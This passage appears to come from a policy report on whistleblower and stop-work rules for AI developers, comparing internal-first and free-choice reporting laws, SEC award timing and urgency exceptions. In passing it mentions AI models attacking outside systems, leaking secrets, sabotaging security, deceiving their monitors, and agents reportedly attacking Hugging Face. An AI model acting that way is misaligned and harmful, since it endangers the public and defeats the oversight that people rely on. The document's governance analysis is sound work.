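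A survey conducted for Transocean shortly before the Deepwater Horizon disaster is less affected by hindsight. According to the national commission on the oil spill, 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Contractors, who made up 118 of the 126 people on the rig, had the most reason for caution.

Workers stop more readily when stopping is routine and causes little disruption. At Toyota's factory in Kentucky, assembly workers pull a cord when they notice a problem. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section. In a 1992 case study for Harvard Business School, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Most of these problems concerned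 quality and were far less serious than a gas leak, but the workers learned that pulling the cord would bring help rather than a reprimand.

The Chemical Safety Board recommended that offshore workers elect representatives who could issue enforceable stop-work orders. In November 2017 it voted three to one to withdraw this and a related recommendation, according to *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* (Barab, 2017). That year the board also noted that the main statute on offshore drilling did not protect whistleblowers (Chemical Safety Board, 2017). Offshore workers may therefore have to rely on their employer's programme or on laws written for other purposes.

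### Refusing dangerous work and clearing a mine

American workers also have a limited legal right to refuse a dangerous task. A federal regulation protects them from punishment if:

- they refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative;
- a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury;
- there is too little time to remove the danger through an ordinary government inspection;
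- they have asked the employer to fix the problem, where possible, without success.

The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1980. Two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory had refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them.

The right covers only danger to the worker who refuses, so it would not help the researcher, who is not in danger herself, but other laws might. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law, which could include releasing a model in violation of SB 53. New York's section 740 protects refusal on the same grounds as reporting, so it covers dangers as well as breaches of law. In Britain, an employer cannot dismiss someone for taking appropriate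 steps to protect "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. On appeal, an employment tribunal applied this protection to a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, so it can cover danger to the public.

None of these laws requires the employer to stop the work. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later said that he had refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger. A manager in Utah signed it instead. Refusing may still cause a delay if few people can do the task, or if someone has to explain in writing why a colleague refused.

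Federal mine inspectors have a stronger power. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine determines how far it extends and orders the operator to withdraw people from that area. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can remove it. The order takes effect at once, and the operator can contest it later. In most other workplaces, federal safety officials need a court order to stop work.

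Miners can trigger this power by asking for an inspection. In February 2012, an anonymous complaint about a rock face at a Kentucky coal mine led to an investigation and an order withdrawing miners, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Decision and Order*. The company later challenged the order. No American official has a comparable power over an AI model. An official who arrived at an AI company would also first need someone to explain the test, whereas a mine inspector can see an unstable rock face.

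### Who can halt work at an AI developer

Published safety frameworks mostly leave these decisions to executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy a model, a safety group advises, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, left deployment decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither document gives ordinary employees the power to halt a training run or a launch. Companies may have internal procedures that give employees more power. Policies on raising concerns cover whom to tell rather than who can stop work.

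Many employees are already technically able to halt a training run. Engineers save the model's state regularly, so they can resume from the last saved copy after a stop. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, mostly because of faulty equipment. If training can recover from several interruptions a day, it could also recover from an occasional stop by a worried employee. But employees may lack assurance that they won't be punished for stopping a run.

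The table compares the three activities an employee might want to stop. The figures are based on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and, as before, $5 billion a year in revenue from a new model.

| Activity | How to halt it | Cost of one day | What might be impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Save the model's state and stop the run | $4.8 million in idle chips | A model with internet access attacks an outside system |
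| Internal deployment | Cut off the model's access to company systems | Lost staff time and half-finished tasks | A model leaks secrets or sabotages security |
| Release | Postpone the launch | $14 million in postponed revenue | Anyone can copy published weights; customers misuse the model |

A one-day halt that would prevent a possible $1 billion of harm is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above about 0.5% for the training run and 1.4% for the release. Boisjoly could not have given NASA a precise probability, but he would almost certainly have put the risk above both thresholds.

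The calculation assumes that a day is long enough to find and fix the problem. It also covers only one halt, and a company could have many mistaken ones. If 3,000 employees could each stop a training run, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, the company would lose about 30 days of training and $144 million a year. That would pay off only if the power to stop runs prevented a $1 billion accident at least once every seven years. Giving that power only to the 300 people who work most closely on the run would cut the cost to about $14 million a year, but might exclude the contractor or security engineer who notices a problem first.

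A careless halt can also do damage. An agent that loses access halfway through repairing a server may leave it broken, and stopping a security monitor would help an intruder. The power to call a halt should therefore cover only activities that engineers have already made safe to interrupt.

A company could limit the disruption further by keeping each halt short. An employee who found that a critical safeguard was missing could stop the launch for 24 hours, and a colleague from another team would come at once to examine the problem, as at Toyota. The launch could resume earlier only if an executive who was not responsible for its date stated in writing why it was safe. The company would not punish anyone for a mistaken halt in good faith, or for failing to call one. The 24-hour limit would also answer Mulloy's objection, because the employee would be asking for a day's delay rather than a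 new rule that might last until April.

With ten hours left, the researcher could use such a power without persuading her manager. Her colleagues would then have a day to check the logs and start a valid test. If the executive restarted the launch anyway, the company would have a record of who had accepted the risk, and she could send an authority a much clearer report.

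## Rules on which channel comes first

The researcher told her manager about the faulty test before she thought about the law. Legislators have to decide whether to require workers to tell the company first and, if so, how long it may take to respond before the law protects a worker who writes to an authority. There are three main designs. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law requires workers to report internally first, with exceptions, while California's SB 53 lets them choose either channel. The third design keeps the free choice but gives workers a reason to tell the company as well. The SEC, the US securities regulator, uses this design in its programme of cash awards for tips about breaches of securities law.

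### Arguments over the order

Business groups have usually wanted whistleblowers to report to the company first. When the SEC was writing the rules for its whistleblower awards in 2010 and 2011, the US Chamber of Commerce urged it to pay only whistleblowers who had reported internally. BusinessEurope, which represents national employers' federations, took a similar position on the EU's Whistleblower Directive. IZA World of Labor, an online economics reference, lists what a company gains from internal reports: less fraud, fewer reports to authorities and therefore fewer fines, and no press stories that could lower its share price or lead shareholders to sue. The public shares only some of these gains. It benefits when a company avoids a fine by repairing a fault, but not when the company avoids the fine because no official heard of the fault.

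A better argument for employers is that their own staff can act quickly and have technical knowledge. Employers can also argue that a company has little reason to pay for investigators and a hotline if workers may ignore them. But free choice may give the company a stronger reason to pay for them, because workers will report internally only if they trust the hotline, whereas an internal-first rule sends the company their reports however badly it runs the hotline.

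Whistleblower groups and many legislators prefer to let workers choose which channel to use first, partly because a required order puts the legal risk on workers. They have to know which conversations count as a report, how long to wait and which exceptions apply, and they can lose their protection if they make a mistake. Schepis (2025), in *Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster*, cites a petition from whistleblower advocates, who point out that many whistleblowers are engineers or computer specialists unfamiliar with official programmes. Schepis, who used to work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, goes further and wants the SEC to stop rewarding internal reports and start paying people who went to the press first.

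*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a legal scholar who takes a middle position. The scholar would put internal reporting first but accepts that if the company does not respond, "it becomes reasonable for an employee to step outside the organization." Many people on both sides could agree with that, but they would still disagree about how long a company may stay silent and who has to prove the silence.

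A worker may also need an outside recipient because her colleagues won't support her. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models a hospital as a repeated game between a whistleblower, managers and a group of colleagues. In the model, colleagues who believe a report may still refuse to confirm it, because giving evidence would expose their own conduct to scrutiny. They can also document a rival account that makes managers doubt the whistleblower. Protecting workers' jobs can therefore increase reports without raising the rate at which managers validate them. The researcher's colleagues have a similar problem, since they ran the invalid test with her. An authority that obtained the logs would depend less on their testimony.

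### From internal-first to free choice in the EU

The European Commission proposed an internal-first rule in April 2018. It would have protected a worker who went to an authority only if the worker had first reported internally and given the company up to three months to act. It made exceptions for workers who had no usable internal channel, who could not reasonably be expected to use one given the subject of the report, or who had good grounds to think that an internal report would undermine an official investigation. The explanatory text also mentioned breaches that needed urgent action to protect health or safety.

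In November 2018 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted to let workers choose which channel to use first. Several governments, including those of France and Germany, wanted to keep the requirement to report internally first. French law had required staff to start with their employer since 2016, except where there was a grave and imminent danger or a risk of irreversible damage. Whistleblower groups and trade unions objected that such a rule sent workers back to the people they were accusing. Negotiators agreed on free choice in March 2019, Parliament approved the text in April by 591 votes to 29, and the Directive became law that October.

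The final text still mildly favours internal reporting. Governments must encourage workers to report internally first when the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. Workers who don't report internally first keep their protection. France dropped its internal-first rule in 2022. Under Germany's 2023 law, employers should give staff incentives to report internally but may not obstruct reports to an authority.

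The Directive's preamble refers to studies showing that most whistleblowers report inside their organisation first. If so, an internal-first rule changes the behaviour of relatively few people, and many of them probably have a reason to avoid reporting to the company. The rule's supporters could answer that some of those people are wrong about their employer, and that reporting internally would have solved the problem sooner.

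### Britain's tests

British law doesn't require a worker to tell her employer before going to a regulator, but she needs stronger grounds for protection as the audience widens. To be protected when she tells her employer, she must reasonably believe that her information tends to show a danger to health or safety, a crime or another failure listed in the law, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. To be protected when she tells a regulator on the official list of "prescribed persons", she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that her information is substantially true. A disclosure to the press must meet further tests, and having already told the employer or a regulator can help her meet them.

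If the researcher worked in London, she could easily use the logs to show that she believed her claim about the test. A colleague who only suspected that a model was deceiving its monitors could safely tell the company but might hesitate to write to a regulator. The remit requirement could be harder for both of them to meet, because officials wrote the list of regulators with older industries in mind. The researcher might try the Health and Safety Executive, which covers dangers to the public from work activities, or a member of Parliament, who can receive reports on any matter within a listed regulator's remit.

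These tests suit urgent risks better than the Commission's first proposal, which would have made workers wait to go to a regulator however good their evidence was. Under the tests, a worker with good evidence can go to a regulator on the first day, while one with weak evidence has a reason to ask colleagues first.

### *Digital Realty* and reports that stay inside

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects some people who report breaches of securities law, but not those who tell only their employer. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected breaches. The company dismissed him in 2014, before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.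 The Court rejected the SEC's broader interpretation of the Act.

Employees of listed companies who report internally are still protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. But they must first complain to the Department of Labor, normally within 180 days, and can recover only their lost pay. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, lets employees who report to the SEC go directly to court and claim twice their lost pay. The ruling therefore gives a cautious employee a reason to write to the SEC before telling her manager, even though the SEC wants to encourage internal reports.

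A legislature can avoid this result by naming internal recipients in the law. SB 53 protects reports to a manager with authority over the worker and to certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover internal reports. Under either measure, the researcher could tell someone in the company first without losing her protection.

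Some companies impose their own internal-first rules. The SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2022) describes how the investment firm Guggenheim Securities forbade staff to contact any regulator without approval from its legal or compliance department. The SEC charged the firm under a rule against impeding reports to the agency, and had brought 14 such cases by then. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

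### Keeping a place in line for 120 days

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. An employee who tells her company first could lose the award to a colleague who goes straight to the SEC. To prevent this, the SEC treats her information as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally, as long as she contacts the agency within 120 days. If the company investigates and then reports the problem itself, she can also receive credit for what the company found.

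The SEC does not require an internal report, but making one can also increase the percentage it pays, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Unreasonable delay can reduce that percentage, as it did for eight awards that year. The delays the agency penalised in 2021 had lasted from about two years to more than five, far longer than the ten days someone might have to stop a launch.

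The Justice Department uses the same 120 days in its programme of awards for reports of corporate crime. Gershel (2026) explains in *Whistleblower Programs* that the department counts the date of the internal report as the date of disclosure to the government. Gershel, who writes for companies and their lawyers, worries that a company that investigates carefully for several months before disclosing a problem may find that its employee holds the earlier date. He advises companies to think about disclosure while they investigate rather than after they finish. The loss of control he describes could benefit the public, because executives have more reason to deal with a dated report if they know it may reach prosecutors.

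Other prosecutors encourage the opposite order. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan offer some people who took part in misconduct an agreement not to prosecute them, but only if the government does not already know about the misconduct. If the company discloses first, the employee loses that chance. Someone who had committed a crime by knowingly certifying a false safety test would therefore do better to go straight to the prosecutors.

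The 120-day rules do not require a worker to wait, so she can tell the company and then the authority on the same day. But a worker who took 120 days as a reasonable time to give her employer would wait far too long on an urgent AI risk. By the end of that period, the researcher's company would have been selling the model for 110 days. At OpenAI, only about 46 days passed between the first signs that its agents were misbehaving and their attack on Hugging Face.

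The rules also preserve a claim to money, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers. An AI law could still date the researcher's report to the authority from the day she messaged her manager. She would then lose nothing by telling the company first. The company could not dismiss her that evening and then argue that she was not yet a whistleblower.

Under a less familiar SEC rule, compliance officers, internal auditors and certain others usually cannot earn an award until 120 days after they report internally, since raising problems inside the company is part of their job. They don't have to wait if they have a reasonable basis to believe that reporting to the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors. In 2015, the SEC paid a compliance officer more than $1 million under this exception. If legislators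 copied the rule for AI, safety researchers, who are often the first to see a danger, might have to wait longest. The exception would also have to cover injury to the public, because an investor may lose nothing when a customer misuses a model.

### How many workers try the company first

Opponents of letting workers choose which channel to use first fear that workers would stop reporting concerns to their employers. The best evidence on this comes from programmes that allow the choice and may reward workers for reporting externally.

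In fiscal year 2021, more than 75% of the insiders who received SEC awards had first raised the concern internally or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew about it. The figure was 50% in lawsuits under the False Claims Act, according to an early version of the study of fraud whistleblowers' careers (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019).

Much of the gap may exist because the two figures cover different groups. The SEC figure covers only people who won an award, while the court sample also includes people whose cases failed, and only about 30% of the cases settled. The SEC figure also counts employees who told nobody but knew a supervisor was aware. It leaves out the roughly 40% of recipients who were not insiders, such as defrauded investors. If none of those outsiders approached the company, about 45% of all recipients had tried the internal route or thought the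 company knew.

Incentives may explain some of the rest. If an SEC whistleblower reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC can treat her report as made on the date she told the company, and she can receive a larger award. The False Claims Act has no such 120-day rule, and the first person to sue usually blocks later suits based on the same facts. An employee who waits for the company to answer could therefore lose the whole reward.

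Employees also seem to consider how their company will react. Heese and colleagues found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker corporate governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many of the employees who reported externally instead may have judged their company correctly, and an internal-first rule would have sent them to the employers least likely to listen.

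*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers. Half made their first report internally, but more than 80% made their last one externally. The sample favours famous cases and includes only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect, so, like other collections of whistleblower stories, it probably exaggerates how often people need to report externally.

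These figures suggest that internal channels would still receive plenty of reports if workers could choose freely between internal and external ones. The figures are less informative about how AI workers would choose in an emergency. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, a pace too slow to help before a launch.

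### Enforcement and the volume of tips

Outside reports appear to help securities regulators. In 2018, the accounting researcher Andrew Call and three co-authors compared American enforcement actions for financial misreporting with and without an employee whistleblower. In the cases with a whistleblower, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and their employees paid larger penalties, and executives received longer prison sentences. The link may not be causal, since employees may be more willing to report severe or obvious frauds, which regulators would have punished heavily anyway. For an urgent AI risk, the earlier start matters more than the size of the penalty, but an earlier prosecution does not necessarily prevent harm.

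An authority can only use reports it has time to read. According to Schepis, the SEC received 3,001 tips in 2012 and about 24,980 in 2024. The SEC counted about 27,000 in 2025. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips and more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the total rose from about 11,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, or by more than a third. The SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in 2025.

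These numbers are weak support for an internal-first rule, though employers could cite them to argue that companies should filter out mistaken reports before they reach the authority. The rule would apply only to workers, and two people who send thousands of tips a year are unlikely to be reporting their own employer. A form that asked whether the sender worked for a developer would help an AI authority more.

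### When a large reward keeps staff uninformed

Free choice with a very large reward for going outside might reduce what employees learn in the first place. Lin Nan of Purdue University and Ronghuo Zheng of the University of Texas at Austin make this argument with an economic model, which McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* summarises. The steps are:

1. A manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw or a breach of regulations.
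2. He decides whether to tell a worker about it.
3. A worker who knows about the defect either fixes it or reports it externally.

With a moderate reward, the manager tells the worker about the defect, and the worker fixes it or occasionally reports it. A very large reward would make the worker more likely to report the defect than to fix it. The manager expects this and tells her nothing, so she can do neither. Raising the reward above a certain level therefore leads to fewer reports.

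Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an outside report would cost the company $100 million. If nobody fixes the defect, there is a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company $200 million, so keeping the defect secret has an expected cost of $20 million. If the worker fixes it, the company loses almost nothing. The manager does better by telling her if the chance that she reports it outside the company is below 20%, because 20% of $100 million is also $20 million.

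At a moderate reward, workers might report 10 out of 100 such defects and fix the other 90. If a larger reward would raise the chance of reporting to 30%, managers would stop sharing the information, and workers would neither report nor fix any of the defects. If each accident would also cost the public $2 billion, the public's expected loss would be $200 million per defect.

This result assumes that the manager learns about the defect first, can keep it from the worker, and can predict how she will respond to the reward. The numerical example also assumes that he leaves the defect in place if he doesn't tell her. The researcher's case doesn't fit the first assumption, because she found the fault and told her manager. But executives at AI companies still decide who can see test results and who attends launch meetings, so they could make it harder for the next researcher to find a fault.

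Workers may also care less about money than the model requires. Beri and Baker found a financial motive in 27% of their cases and a moral one in at least 87%, although rewards were rarely available. Zheng acknowledges that his study is theoretical and uses no real-world data. His example is the blood-testing company Theranos, whose founder restricted information so tightly that staff struggled to piece together what was wrong. The case shows how secrecy can prolong a danger, but not that rewards caused the secrecy, since the founder had other reasons to hide a device that did not work.

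*Whistleblowing and Information System Design* presents a related model in which the manager chooses how informative the company's early-warning system will be. If whistleblowing is impossible, he chooses a perfectly informative system. If it is possible, the reward for whistleblowing is large, and a defect seems unlikely at the outset, he chooses a pessimistically biased one. An AI company's equivalent might be a monitor that raises so many alarms that nobody can tell much from any one of them.

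Beri and Baker nevertheless recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay a share of the penalty, perhaps 10% to 30% as the SEC does. Whether that is wise depends on the size of the fine. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, or between six and seven months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, which seems unlikely to make managers hide information. But if the EU fined a company with $5 billion in turnover the full 3%, a 30% share would be $45 million, and Nan and Zheng's argument would be a good reason to cap the award. Their argument is a much weaker objection to a free-choice rule that offers protection but no reward.

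### Ten days under each rule

The table applies the rules to the researcher's case, assuming that each rule covers her kind of concern and that she reports internally ten days before the launch. In the last row, the wait affects only her award.

| Rule | What she must do before writing to an authority | When she can write without losing out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-first with a wait (EU proposal, 2018) | Report internally and allow up to three months, unless an exception applies | Up to about 80 days after the launch |
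| Internal-first with notice only (New York) | Make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, unless an exception applies | The same day |
| Free choice (SB 53, EU Directive) | Nothing | The same day |
| Free choice with incentives (SEC, most employees) | Nothing, though an internal report may increase an award | The same day |
| Wait for compliance staff (SEC), extended to safety researchers | Report internally and allow 120 days, unless an exception applies | 110 days after the launch |

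Since she has already told her manager, she is as free to report externally under New York's internal-first rule as under California's free-choice rule. For an urgent risk, the length of any required wait matters more than which recipient comes first. Notifying the company can take an hour, and it gives the person best placed to rerun the test a chance to do so. If she then had to wait three months, she could not make a protected report to an authority before the launch unless an exception applied.

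A notice requirement can still cause harm when the manager is hostile, because he might delete the logs or use the warning to find out who else knows. New York excuses a worker from notifying her employer if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would conceal the evidence, or that he already knows about the problem and will not correct it. Even if the researcher had said nothing, she could rely on the second exception once she learned that her manager had decided to ship.

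Having to wait before reporting externally would do less damage when safety practice is declining slowly than when someone is stealing model weights. During a theft, even an hour's notice is too long if the person who must receive it is asleep. A worker should be able to call the police and the company's security staff in whichever order is faster.

Letting people choose either channel, with a modest incentive to report internally, suits the widest range of these cases. The law could protect the researcher starting with her first message to her manager, keep that date as the date of her report if she later went to an authority, and let her write to both on the same day. Employers would no longer be guaranteed to hear first, but evidence from the SEC and the False Claims Act suggests they often still would.

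### Who judges whether a danger is urgent

A legislature that chooses an internal-first rule needs an exception for urgent dangers, and someone has to decide when it applies. Some of New York's exceptions depend on what the worker reasonably believes, but the one for urgency applies only where "there is an imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety". An honest worker might therefore lose her protection if a court found years later that the danger was never imminent. The researcher would be especially at risk, since she cannot prove an imminent danger.

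Letting the employer decide whether the exception applies would defeat its purpose. An authority could decide instead, for example by having a duty officer confirm by telephone that the worker does not have to wait. That would give her certainty, but the call would itself be the outside report that the rule was supposed to delay. It would be simpler to protect any worker who reasonably believed, on the facts she had at the time, that waiting was unsafe. A court could still reject a claim of urgency that no reasonable person in her position would have made. The SEC takes a similar approach with compliance staff who go to it early.

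Employers can fairly object that almost everything looks urgent at a company that releases models quickly. If a developer launches a model every six weeks and workers treat any concern in the 30 days before a launch as urgent, the exception for urgent concerns would apply on 30 of every 42 days. But in an industry this fast, most of the decisions that workers want to question would be made before a long waiting period ended.

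A test based on dates would leave less room for argument. A worker could go straight to the authority if the harm might become irreversible before the company had to answer her. The researcher would have to show when the launch was due and why the missing result concerned a serious risk, and she could document both. If the company postponed the launch until it had answered her, the exception would no longer apply, and the company would have time to deal with her concern internally.
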